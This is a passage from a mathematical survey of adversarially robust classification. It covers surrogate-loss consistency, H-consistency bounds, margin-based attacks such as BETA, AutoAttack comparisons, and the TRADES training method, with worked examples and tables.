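For the ρ-margin loss, the second and third assumptions mean that some model gives every input a margin of at least ρ, where ρ > ε. An input with a margin of ε or less has a loss of at least 1 − ε/ρ, so the share of such inputs is at most the ρ-margin risk divided by 1 − ε/ρ. The adversarial error therefore falls to 0 as the risk does, which explains the guarantee.

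A second simulation tests whether the third assumption is needed. The positive inputs lie on a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994), and the negative inputs lie on its reflection through the origin. With ε = 0.1, the weight vector (1, 0) gives every input a margin of 0.109 and has no adversarial error. The table lists the linear model that minimises each loss, with the first four losses shifted right by 0.2 as before.

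| Loss | Angle in radians | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.355 | 0.078 |
| Ramp | 1.355 | 0.078 |
| Sigmoid | 1.350 | 0.078 |
| Logistic | 1.334 | 0.076 |
| max(0, 0.05 − α) | 0.524 | 0.011 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | 0 | 0 |

The first four losses reward margins well above 0.109. Turning the weight vector towards the long direction of the segments raises the average margin, but leaves the inputs near the ends at height 0 within the adversary's reach. The fifth loss is convex and equals 0 for every margin of at least 0.05, so several models have zero surrogate loss, including some with margins below ε. Only the ρ-margin loss satisfies all the assumptions, and it gives the best model. This required a ρ just above ε and no larger than the best achievable margin, which a practitioner would not know in advance.

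Awasthi and colleagues state a similar theorem for the adversarial ρ-margin loss and every symmetric class. It assumes that some model has no adversarial error and that some model reaches the lowest ρ-margin risk on the original data. These assumptions are too weak. Suppose the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are equally likely and both have label +1, with ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6. The weight vector (1, 0) gives both a margin of 0.6, so it has no adversarial error and no ρ-margin loss on the original data.

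| Weight vector | Margins | Adversarial error | ρ-margin risk, original data | Adversarial ρ-margin risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.833 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and −0.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.583 |

Under attack, both margins of the first model fall to 0.1, where the ρ-margin loss is still 0.833. The second model misclassifies one input under attack but has a low loss on the other, so its average loss is lower. Every linear model without adversarial error has an adversarial ρ-margin risk of at least 0.833, so minimising this risk cannot produce such a model. The guarantee holds if some model has an adversarial ρ-margin risk of 0, which here would require margins of at least ρ + ε. In that case, however, the plain upper bound on the error is already enough.

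### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

An H-consistency bound is the version of the Ψ-transform for a restricted class, with an extra term for the conflict between inputs. The *minimizability gap* of a loss is the difference between the lowest risk that one model in H can reach and the average of the lowest conditional risks, where each input may use a different model:

$$M_\ell(H)=\inf_{f\in H}R_\ell(f)-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{f\in H}C_\ell(f,x,\eta(x))\Big].$$

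Here ℓ is any loss, including an adversarial one, and C_ℓ is its expected value at x. The gap is never negative, and on clean data it is 0 if H contains all measurable functions.

For the adversarial 0/1 loss, the gap can be positive even when the class contains all measurable functions. In the earlier example with inputs at −2, 0.5 and 3 and ε = 1.5, for each input there is a function that classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, but no single function does this for both −2 and 0.5. The average of the lowest conditional errors is 0 and the lowest adversarial error is 1/3, so the gap is 1/3.

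Write M for the gap of the adversarial 0/1 loss, M_φ for the gap of the adversarial surrogate, and R^ε_{\*,H} and R^ε_{φ,\*,H} for the lowest risks in H. An H-consistency bound has the form

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{*,H}+M\ \le\ \Gamma\Big(R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi,*,H}+M_\phi\Big)$$

for all f in H and all distributions, with a non-decreasing function Γ.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, the 2025 monograph on such bounds, shows that adversarial training with convex losses has no useful bound of this form. The same is true of symmetric losses such as the sigmoid, for which φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant. If H contains the constant 0 and has a distinguishing input, a counterexample puts all the data at that input and makes both labels equally likely, so both gaps are 0. The constant 0 has the lowest surrogate risk, but if a score of 0 counts as a mistake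 for both labels, its adversarial error is 1, while the minimum is 1/2. Any valid Γ must therefore be at least 1/2 everywhere, including at 0.

For the ρ-margin loss, the monograph proves a linear bound. To derive one for a symmetric class, let s(x) be the largest value of min(1, m/ρ) that any model reaches at x, where m is its lowest score in the ε-ball. At an input with s(x) > 0, the lowest conditional ρ-margin risk is 1 − max(η, 1 − η)·s(x). Two kinds of model have excess error there:

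- A model with both signs in the ball has an excess error of max(η, 1 − η) and an excess surrogate loss of max(η, 1 − η)·s(x).
- A model that predicts the less likely label on the whole ball has an excess error of |2η − 1| and an excess surrogate loss of at least |2η − 1|·s(x).

The excess error is therefore at most the excess surrogate loss divided by s(x). We write s for the smallest value of s(x) over all inputs that some model can protect. If s > 0, the bound holds with Γ(t) = t/s. A class that contains every constant score up to B has s ≥ min(1, B/ρ), so the factor 1/s is at most ρ/B when B < ρ and at most 1 otherwise.

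For the class of all measurable functions, s is 1 and the two gaps are equal, because the 0/1 loss and the ρ-margin loss have the same lowest risks, both at each input and overall. The gaps cancel, which leaves the linear bound of Frank and Niles-Weed.

In a restricted class, the gaps usually differ. In the example with two inputs, the gap is 0.4 for the 0/1 loss and 0.06 for the ρ-margin loss, and s is 0.1. For f(x) = −x, the left side of the bound is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the right side is 10 × (0 + 0.06) = 0.6, so the bound holds with equality. This model has the lowest surrogate risk in H, but its error is 0.2 above the optimum. An H-consistency bound therefore guarantees a nearly optimal error only if the surrogate's gap is small compared with s, or if the gaps cancel as they do for all measurable functions.

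### Gaussian classes

Assumptions about the data can remove the conflict between inputs. *Provable Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) studies linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures, and examines when convex losses are calibrated in that setting. In the simplest case, the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance σ²I.

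For a linear model with weights of length 1, the margin y·f(x) is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ. A Euclidean adversary subtracts ε from every margin. The adversarial error is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-w\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

which falls as w·μ grows. The adversarial risk of any non-constant, non-increasing surrogate, if it is finite, falls in the same way. Both are lowest when w points in the direction of μ, so every such loss, convex or not, is consistent for this class and distribution.

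This holds for every radius, whereas over all measurable functions convex losses fail on this distribution once ε reaches half the distance between the means. Requiring w to have length 1 rules out the nearly constant score functions that cause the failure. If w can have any length, convex losses fail again at the same radius, because for ε ≥ ‖μ‖ a convex loss is lowest at w = 0, and very short weight vectors in any direction are close to optimal.

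Bao and colleagues ran simulations on such a mixture, with means (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3) and standard deviation 0.1. They trained linear models with a bias term on 500 points and normalised the parameters after every step. The ramp and sigmoid losses approached the lowest adversarial error and the hinge loss came close, but the logistic loss failed. They say this agrees with the theory, since the logistic loss is not calibrated. But the optimal classifier minimises the logistic risk on this distribution, even with a bias term, because a convex loss does best with a bias of 0 when the classes are symmetric. So the failure must come from the finite sample or the optimisation.

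The second data set has a standard deviation of 0.142, and positive inputs close to the boundary are labelled −1 instead. The hinge loss failed on this data set too, while the ramp and sigmoid losses again approached the lowest error.

The evidence for calibrated losses is weaker on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a shift of 0.5. The table shows the average adversarial error over 50 trials for three of the pairs and the mean over all nine pairs that include the digit 0.

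| Pair | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.321 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.233 | 0.340 | 0.233 | 0.269 |
| 0 and 9 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.279 |
| Mean of nine pairs | 0.103 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.286 |

The ramp loss has the lowest mean error, but its shift of 0.5 is outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 in which it is calibrated for all inputs at this radius. The sigmoid loss is calibrated, but the hinge loss has a lower error on seven of the nine pairs. Calibration also cannot explain the large difference between the hinge and logistic losses, since neither is calibrated.

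## What a surrogate loss does not tell about a fixed classifier

Consistency describes what happens as training drives the surrogate risk towards its lowest value. It does not justify using the surrogate loss to evaluate a network that is already trained. We might search for the perturbation with the highest loss to see whether an adversary can make the network fail, or compare the adversarial surrogate risks of two networks to see which is more robust. Both methods can mislead us even if we compute every loss exactly.

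### Attacks that maximise the surrogate

With two classes, the point in the ε-ball with the lowest margin also has the highest loss, so searching for the highest loss finds a mistake if the ball contains one.

With more than two classes, a network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, so it depends on all the wrong classes together, but the network makes a mistake as soon as one wrong class has a higher logit than the true class.

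Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes and two input features, x₁ and x₂. The logits are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), the input is (0, −1), and the true class is the first. The adversary may move the input by up to 0.8 in the Euclidean norm.

| Perturbation | Logits | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | correct |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | correct |
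| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.399 | 0.920 | wrong |

Of all the allowed perturbations, (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy. It brings the scores of both wrong classes close to that of the true class, but neither exceeds it. The other perturbation raises only the third class's score relative to the true class, which is enough to cause a mistake even though the loss is lower. The cross-entropy attack fails in this way at every radius between 0.71 and 1. Below 0.71 no mistake is possible, and above 1 the attack succeeds.

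With many classes, a correct prediction can have a much higher cross-entropy than a wrong one. If the wrong classes share their probability evenly, the true class can be the most likely with a probability just above 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log K. A wrong prediction can have a cross-entropy as low as log 2, or 0.693, when the true class and one wrong class each have half of the probability. The two limits are equal for two classes, but log K is 2.303 for ten classes and 4.605 for a hundred.

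### Separate objectives for the attacker and the trainer

Robey and colleagues attribute the failure to having the trainer minimize an upper bound on the error while the adversary maximizes it. Lowering the bound also lowers the maximum possible error, but raising it may leave the error at 0.

They therefore keep the surrogate for the trainer and give the adversary a different objective, the negative margin f_j − f_y, which is positive when a wrong class j scores higher than the true class y. The adversary maximises it over all wrong classes and all points within reach. A positive maximum means the adversary has found a mistake, a negative maximum means no mistake exists, and a maximum of exactly 0 is a tie. The negative margin is also differentiable wherever the network is, so the adversary can use gradients.

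Training then becomes a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem is a constraint of another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \eta^*\in\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_\theta(x+\eta)_j-f_\theta(x+\eta)_y\big].$$

Here ℓ is the surrogate, usually the cross-entropy. The game is no longer zero-sum because the trainer and the adversary optimise different quantities. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, to the same argument.

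The resulting attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate projected gradient search on the negative margin of each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest value. In the three-class example, the search for the third class reaches 0.131, so the classifier misclassifies the perturbed input. The training method, BETA-AT, runs this attack on each training example and then updates the network using the cross-entropy at the perturbed input.

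Robey and colleagues claim that the usual formulation voids all guarantees on robustness. This goes too far. As with two classes, the usual objective divided by log 2 is still an upper bound on the adversarial error, because every mistake has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. The bilevel objective gives a tighter bound:

$$\text{adversarial error}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x+\eta^*),y)]}{\log 2}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\eta),y)]}{\log 2}.$$

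In the three-class example, the three values are 1, 1.33 and 1.40. In practice, when BETA-AT's search finds a point that the network misclassifies, it trains on that point, whereas the usual method may train on one that the network classifies correctly.

The bilevel formulation doesn't make the cross-entropy consistent. With two classes, the lowest margin and the highest cross-entropy occur at the same point, so the two objectives are identical. On the ball with two identical classes, the functions f_n still minimise this objective in the limit, but their adversarial error is 1. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of BETA to future work, but it fails for this distribution, so it can't be guaranteed in general.

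### Robust overfitting

In ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. This is called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues tested whether their method avoids it, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with an adversary that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

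The table compares training with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to training with ten steps of BETA. It gives each method's test accuracy (%) at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and at the last checkpoint. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack on test images | PGD, best | PGD, last | BETA-AT, best | BETA-AT, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
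| None | 83.71 | 83.21 | 85.37 | 85.30 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.91 | 39.45 | 45.22 | 45.00 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.64 | 40.21 | 44.54 | 44.36 |
| APGD | 44.36 | 42.62 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

An attack finds only real errors but may miss some, so each figure is an upper limit on the true accuracy under attack, and the lowest figure in a column is the closest to it. Judged by the lowest figure, the PGD-trained network's accuracy falls from 43.6 to 39.5 per cent, while the BETA-trained network's stays at about 44 per cent.

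Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is caused by using the wrong surrogate. Their experiment shows that BETA-AT avoids it in this setting, but BETA changes the amount of computation as well as the loss. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, so it needs much more computation than PGD with the same number of steps. A PGD attack with nine random starts would have been a fairer comparison. The advantage is also mostly at the last checkpoint, and stopping training at the best checkpoint gives almost the same robustness with either method.

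### Reflected surrogates

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) also gives the adversary its own objective in the two-class case. It reflects the surrogate about the origin, replacing φ(α) with −φ(−α), so the logistic loss becomes −log(1 + exp(α)). This function is never positive, so it is a lower bound on the 0/1 loss, as the argument about bounds seems to require.

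However, the original and the reflected logistic loss both decrease as the margin grows, so with two classes the same perturbation maximizes both. The reflection can change how quickly gradient ascent finds that perturbation. At a margin of 5, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.007 and its reflection has a slope of −0.993. If the length of each step is proportional to the gradient, an attack on a confidently correct prediction barely moves under the logistic loss but moves quickly under its reflection. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, such as the PGD attack described in the first section, don't benefit from the reflection unless the logistic loss's gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

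Mianjy and Arora use the reflected loss to prove that the PGD attack converges when networks with one hidden layer are trained. For linearly separable data, they also show how many iterations adversarial training as a whole needs, for any width and any starting weights. No comparable guarantee exists for the deep networks in the experiments above.

For the adversary's objective, ranking every mistake above every correct prediction matters more than being an upper or a lower bound. The negative margin ranks them this way for any number of classes, but the cross-entropy does so only for two.

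### How many mistakes an attack misses

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, compare attacks that differ in their loss. One runs APGD on the cross-entropy. Another runs it on a ratio of logits,

$$-\frac{f_y-\max_{j\ne y}f_j}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}},$$

where f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio is negative for correct predictions and positive for mistakes. In the three-class example, it is −1 at the point that the cross-entropy attack chooses and 0.12 at the mistake. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

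AutoAttack, the standard benchmark, combines four attacks, including one that uses the cross-entropy and a targeted one that uses the logit ratio. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one ResNet-18 for each data set.

| Data set | Classes | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Logit-ratio attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.59 | 58.39 | 57.61 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.45 | 33.55 | 28.85 | 27.68 |
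| ImageNet | 1,000 | 52.92 | 29.36 | 27.34 | 25.26 |

On CIFAR-100, the classifier's accuracy is 33.55 per cent under the cross-entropy attack, 5.87 points higher than under AutoAttack. The test set has 10,000 images, so the cross-entropy attack failed on at least 587 images where the classifier can be made to err. The logit-ratio attack succeeded on at least 470 of the images where the cross-entropy attack failed.

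These numbers are not enough to tell why the cross-entropy attack failed. The cross-entropy may be highest at a correctly classified point, as in the three-class example, or APGD may have stopped before it reached the maximum, perhaps because the gradient is tiny when the logits are large. The logit ratio helps with both problems.

The gap between the two losses doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes, though we might expect it to if the first explanation were the whole story. It is 0.8 points for 10 classes, 4.7 for 100 and 2.0 for 1,000, but these are three different networks. The cross-entropy attack also isn't always weaker. On one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested, it reduced the accuracy to 67.08 per cent, while the logit-ratio attack reduced it only to 68.89 per cent.

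A poor search for adversarial perturbations can do far more damage than a poor loss. Robey and colleagues also trained a network with the single-step fast gradient sign method. After training, its accuracy was 94 per cent against that attack and 0 per cent against APGD.

Attacks on the margin find almost as many mistakes as AutoAttack in much less time. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, accuracy under 30 steps of BETA was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA was about five times as fast on average. The targeted logit-ratio attack in AutoAttack found at least as many mistakes as BETA on all nine networks. BETA's advantage is therefore its simplicity, since it uses a standard optimiser and a single start.

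### Ranking two models

Even if the adversary's search is perfect, so that we know the exact adversarial surrogate risks of two models, the model with the lower surrogate risk can still make more mistakes.

Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank models in the same order as the adversarial error, whatever the data and the models. They proved that the only ones are

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,s\text{ is wrong for }y\,],\qquad a>0.$$

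This is the 0/1 loss times a positive constant, plus an offset b_y that may depend on the label. The answer is the same if the limit is on the adversary's average move instead of on each move, or even if there is no adversary.

The proof constructs data on which any other loss fails:

- If two correct scores for the same label have different losses, a model that is always right but has the higher loss can lose to a model that has the lower loss on most inputs and is wrong on a few.
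- If two wrong scores for the same label have different losses, many cheap mistakes can beat fewer expensive ones. For the hinge loss, mistakes at a margin of −0.1 on 60 per cent of the data add 0.66 to the risk. Mistakes at a margin of −5 on 40 per cent of the data add 2.4.
- If a mistake costs more for one label than for another, a model can make more mistakes at a lower total cost by making them on the cheaper label.

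The offset b_y does not change how models rank by risk. The adversary cannot change the labels, so the offsets add the same amount to every model's risk.

No continuous surrogate has this form, so every continuous surrogate ranks some pair of models wrongly. The theorem also has a consequence for the H-consistency of the previous section. The losses in the formula are the only ones that are H-consistent for every class of exactly two models, because this requires always giving the higher risk to the model with more mistakes.

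### Near-total error against none

The second theorem of Le and colleagues shows that a model with an adversarial error as close to 1 as desired can have a lower adversarial surrogate risk than a model with an adversarial error of 0. They construct such a pair of models for every radius ε, for the cross-entropy and many other losses.

A loss allows this construction if, for some label,

$$\inf_{\text{correct scores}}\ell\ <\ \inf_{\text{wrong scores}}\ell\ \le\ \sup_{\text{correct scores}}\ell.$$

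That is, confident correct predictions have a lower loss than any mistake, but the loss of barely correct ones is about equal to the lowest loss of any mistake, or higher. A continuous, non-increasing function of the margin meets this condition whenever it is lower at some positive margin than at 0. All six surrogates from the first section meet it, including the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid, which are adversarially consistent. The logit ratio also meets it, so although it is a good objective for finding one network's mistakes, it is no better than the others for comparing two networks.

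For a small example, suppose that 90 per cent of the data are at x = 2 with label +1 and 10 per cent are at x = −8 with label −1, with ε = 1. Compare the two linear models

$$f(x)=0.5\,(x-1.02),\qquad g(x)=0.0125\,(x+3).$$

Both f and g classify the original data correctly. The adversary moves the first input to 1 and the second to −7. Then f has margins of −0.01 and 4.01, while g has a margin of 0.05 on both inputs. The table again uses ρ = 1 and τ = 1.

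| Adversarial risk | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 loss | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| Logistic | 0.630 | 0.668 |
| Exponential | 0.911 | 0.951 |
| Sigmoid | 0.454 | 0.488 |
| ρ-margin | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.664 | 0.721 |

All six surrogates give a lower loss to f, which fails on 90 per cent of the data, than to g, which never fails. On that 90 per cent, f is wrong and g is right by such narrow margins that the loss of f is hardly higher. On the remaining 10 per cent, f has a slightly lower loss because it is confident there. If the points that f gets wrong made up 99 per cent of the data and all the scores near the boundary were closer to 0, f could have an error of 0.99 and still have the lower surrogate loss.

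The ranking by surrogate risk also depends on the scale of the scores, which reflects each classifier's confidence. Multiplying g by 100 changes none of its predictions, but it raises both margins to 5 and lowers the logistic risk from 0.668 to 0.007.

### Pairs of trained networks

Le and colleagues looked for such reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks by comparing the ResNet-18 from the table of attacks with eight other networks. For each image and network, they used their own attack to collect candidate points and computed the worst error and the worst cross-entropy over the same candidates. On the full test set, one of the eight networks had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18.

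For each pair, they also built a more extreme case from a single unmodified test image. One network misclassifies the image, while the other is correct on all its candidate points. Their errors are therefore 1 and 0, but the network with error 1 has the lower cross-entropy. Le and colleagues selected the images to produce this result, so these cases show that trained networks can behave like f and g, but not how often they do.

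The computed risks are also lower than the true worst-case risks, because they cover only the candidate points. The attack searches for the nearest misclassified point and ends close to the decision boundary, where the cross-entropy is usually below its maximum. A full search for the highest cross-entropy could rank the networks differently.

### Why this does not contradict consistency

Consistency, as Frank and Niles-Weed define it, concerns only minimising sequences. In the example with f and g, the lowest surrogate risk is 0 for all six losses because the two classes are far apart. Both models have surrogate risks well above 0, so consistency does not require the model with the lower surrogate risk to have the lower adversarial error. If further training of either model brought its surrogate risk close to 0, its adversarial error would also approach 0.

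For the ρ-margin loss, the linear bound from the section on convergence also limits how wrong a ranking can be. If f has a lower adversarial ρ-margin risk than g, then

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{\varepsilon}(g)\ \le\ R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho}(g)-R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi_\rho,*}.$$

This holds because the excess error of f is at most its excess surrogate risk, which is lower than g's. In the example, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.95. If g were within 0.01 of the lowest ρ-margin risk, any model with a lower risk could have an error at most 0.01 higher than g's.

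If a loss isn't consistent, a classifier's surrogate risk can be close to the minimum while its adversarial error is not. In the example of the ball with two identical classes, each f_n has a lower logistic risk than some constant score but twice the adversarial error, and both logistic risks can be as close to the minimum as we like.

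## What a consistent objective costs in training

Every loss that is adversarially consistent for all distributions is non-convex. The two standard examples, the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid, are also flat or nearly flat at margins far below 0, so badly misclassified inputs have little effect on gradient descent even though they most need correcting. Common robust training methods build on cross-entropy instead. They give up consistency for some distributions to get useful gradients on these inputs.

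### Small gradients on wrong predictions

Some loss of gradient is unavoidable. The criterion C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0) means that φ(α) + φ(−α) < 2φ(0) for some α > 0, which we can rearrange to

$$\phi(-\alpha)-\phi(0)<\phi(0)-\phi(\alpha).$$

A consistent loss must rise less between margins 0 and −α than it falls between 0 and α, so it is flatter on average for these wrong predictions than for the correct ones. A convex loss is always at least as steep on the wrong side. At a margin of −5, the magnitude of the slope is 0.993 for the logistic loss, 0.0025 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, and 0 for the ρ-margin loss.

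The slope of the ρ-margin loss has magnitude 1/ρ for margins between 0 and ρ, and is 0 elsewhere. Adversarial training applies this loss to the lowest margin in the ε-ball around each input, so an input contributes to the gradient only if the network classifies the whole ball correctly but with a lowest margin below ρ.

On the ball with two identical classes, for example, every worst-case margin of f_n is negative, so the gradient of its ρ-margin risk is 0. Consistency implies that f_n is not close to optimal under this loss, yet gradient descent starting at f_n stays there.

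Increasing ρ widens the band of margins where the gradient is nonzero, but it lowers the slope within that band and requires larger margins for the loss to reach zero. Decreasing ρ brings the loss closer to the 0/1 loss, but the steeper slope then affects very few inputs. The linear risk bound has a factor of 1 for every ρ, so it doesn't help in choosing a value. Changing ρ is equivalent to rescaling the scores, since φ_ρ(α) = φ₁(α/ρ). A network that can scale its output freely can undo the change, so ρ matters mainly through its interaction with the initial scores, the learning rate and any limit on the weights.

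Choosing the sigmoid's shift τ involves a clearer trade-off. The table lists the size of the slope at two margins and the factor that converts excess surrogate risk into excess adversarial error on any distribution.

| τ | Slope at margin 0 | Slope at margin −3 | Factor in the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.041 | 105 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.018 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0003 | 5.3 |

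With τ = 0.1, an undecided input gives almost the largest gradient this loss can have, but an excess surrogate risk of 0.001 still allows an excess error of 0.105. With τ = 5, the same excess risk allows an excess error of only 0.0053, but an undecided input gives less than 3 per cent of the maximum gradient. The loss is then steepest at margin 5, so most of the gradient comes from inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Setting τ = 1 looks like a reasonable compromise, but the slope at two margins and a bound that may be loose aren't enough to determine the best τ for a given network.

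A flat loss can reduce accuracy even on unperturbed images. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trained a ResNet-34 on such images with several losses, including the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class. With two classes, this is the sigmoid loss of the difference between the two scores. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the mean absolute error reached an accuracy of 90.35 per cent, compared with 92.59 for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 8.99 per cent, compared with 70.93.

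If p is the probability the network assigns to the true class, the derivative with respect to that class's score has magnitude 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for the mean absolute error. An untrained network with 100 classes has p near 0.01, so the derivative for the mean absolute error is about 100 times smaller. Mao and colleagues also found this loss difficult to optimise. They give a second explanation for its low accuracy, that its H-consistency bound loosens as the number of classes grows, but a looser bound cannot by itself make a network less accurate. The mean absolute error is not adversarially consistent, so the experiment illustrates the effect of small gradients but does not test a consistent loss.

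One remedy is to start training with cross-entropy and switch to a consistent loss once most worst-case margins are positive or close to 0. This requires choosing when to switch, and inputs still badly misclassified at that point will contribute little to training afterwards.

### TRADES

A different approach is to keep a convex loss and change what it measures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial error into two parts:

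$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)=R(f)+B^{\varepsilon}(f).$$

R(f) is the ordinary classification error, also called the natural error. B^ε(f) is the boundary error, the probability that the classifier is right on the original input but the adversary can change the prediction. In the earlier example with three inputs on the line and ε = 1, the score f(x) = x has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1/3.

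Their method, TRADES, has a surrogate for each part:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(y\,f(x)\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the original input. The second, which doesn't contain the label, is small if the score keeps its sign throughout the ε-ball and is far from 0, and large if the adversary can reach a confident score of the opposite sign. Lowering λ increases the penalty for such a change of sign.

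For more than two classes, the first term becomes the cross-entropy. The second becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions at x and x′, divided by λ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. *THAT* (2021) points out that it has a weakness when there are many classes, because labels with almost no probability can make up most of the divergence.

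In each training step, the algorithm adds a little random noise to x and then runs projected gradient descent to look for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction at x. Without the noise, the search would not move, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 at x and so has zero gradient there. The algorithm then updates the network on the sum of the two terms. The second term needs no labels, so the algorithm can also compute it on unlabelled images.

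The justification is a theorem. If φ is consistent on clean data and φ(0) ≥ 1, then for every f, every distribution and every λ > 0,

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)-R^{*}\ \le\ \Psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^{*}\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The proof treats the two parts of the error separately. The Ψ-transform of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the excess natural error by the first term on the right. For the boundary error, if the classifier gets an input x right but the adversary can change the prediction, then some x′ within reach has a score of 0 or of the opposite sign. So f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, and the loss is at least φ(0) ≥ 1. The average of this loss is therefore at least the boundary error.

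The training objective leaves out the Ψ⁻¹ in this bound, and Zhang and colleagues rely on the choice of λ to make up for the difference. They also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case, meaning that for every value of the left side, some combination of distribution, score function and λ makes the two sides almost equal.

In a test on the handwritten digits 1 and 3, the adversarial error and its bound were within 0.007 of each other, but both were close to 0 because the task is easy. At λ = 2, the error was 0.57 per cent and the bound was about 1.24 per cent, more than twice as large.

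### The theorem refers to the clean optimum

The left side of the theorem subtracts R\*, the lowest error without an adversary. Adversarial consistency concerns how far a classifier's adversarial error is from R^ε_\*, the lowest adversarial error, which may be much higher than R\*.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on the original data, but the adversary can make it misclassify every input by moving the input into a neighbouring stripe.

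| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The lowest adversarial error is 1/2 and R\* is 0, so the left side of the theorem is at least 1/2 for every classifier. The right side is an upper bound on the left, so it can never approach 0, and it can't be used to identify the best robust classifier. For the constant score 1 with the hinge loss and λ = 1, the right side is 1, so the theorem allows an adversarial error of 1, although this classifier's error is 1/2, the lowest possible.

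The KL version of TRADES is not adversarially consistent for any λ. On the ball with two identical classes, the cross-entropy of f_n tends to log 2, the lowest possible value when both labels are equally likely. The predictions at any two points approach each other, so the KL divergence tends to 0. The functions f_n therefore minimise the TRADES objective in the limit, but their adversarial error stays at 1.

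The original two-class version does better on this example when λ is small, because its second term also penalises scores near 0. With the logistic loss and λ = 1, the objective of f_n tends to 1.39, while a constant score of 1.45 gives 1.05. For λ ≥ 4, the constant 0 is optimal and the counterexample works, as before.

If some classifier is both accurate and robust, so that R^ε_\* equals R\*, the theorem measures the distance from the correct optimum. Even then, the guarantee is useful only if the right-hand side becomes small.

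### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Minimizing a consistent adversarial loss leads to the lowest adversarial error, regardless of the natural error. In the stripes example, it would lead towards a constant classifier that misclassifies about half of the original inputs. Many users would not accept this, since most inputs they receive may not be adversarial.

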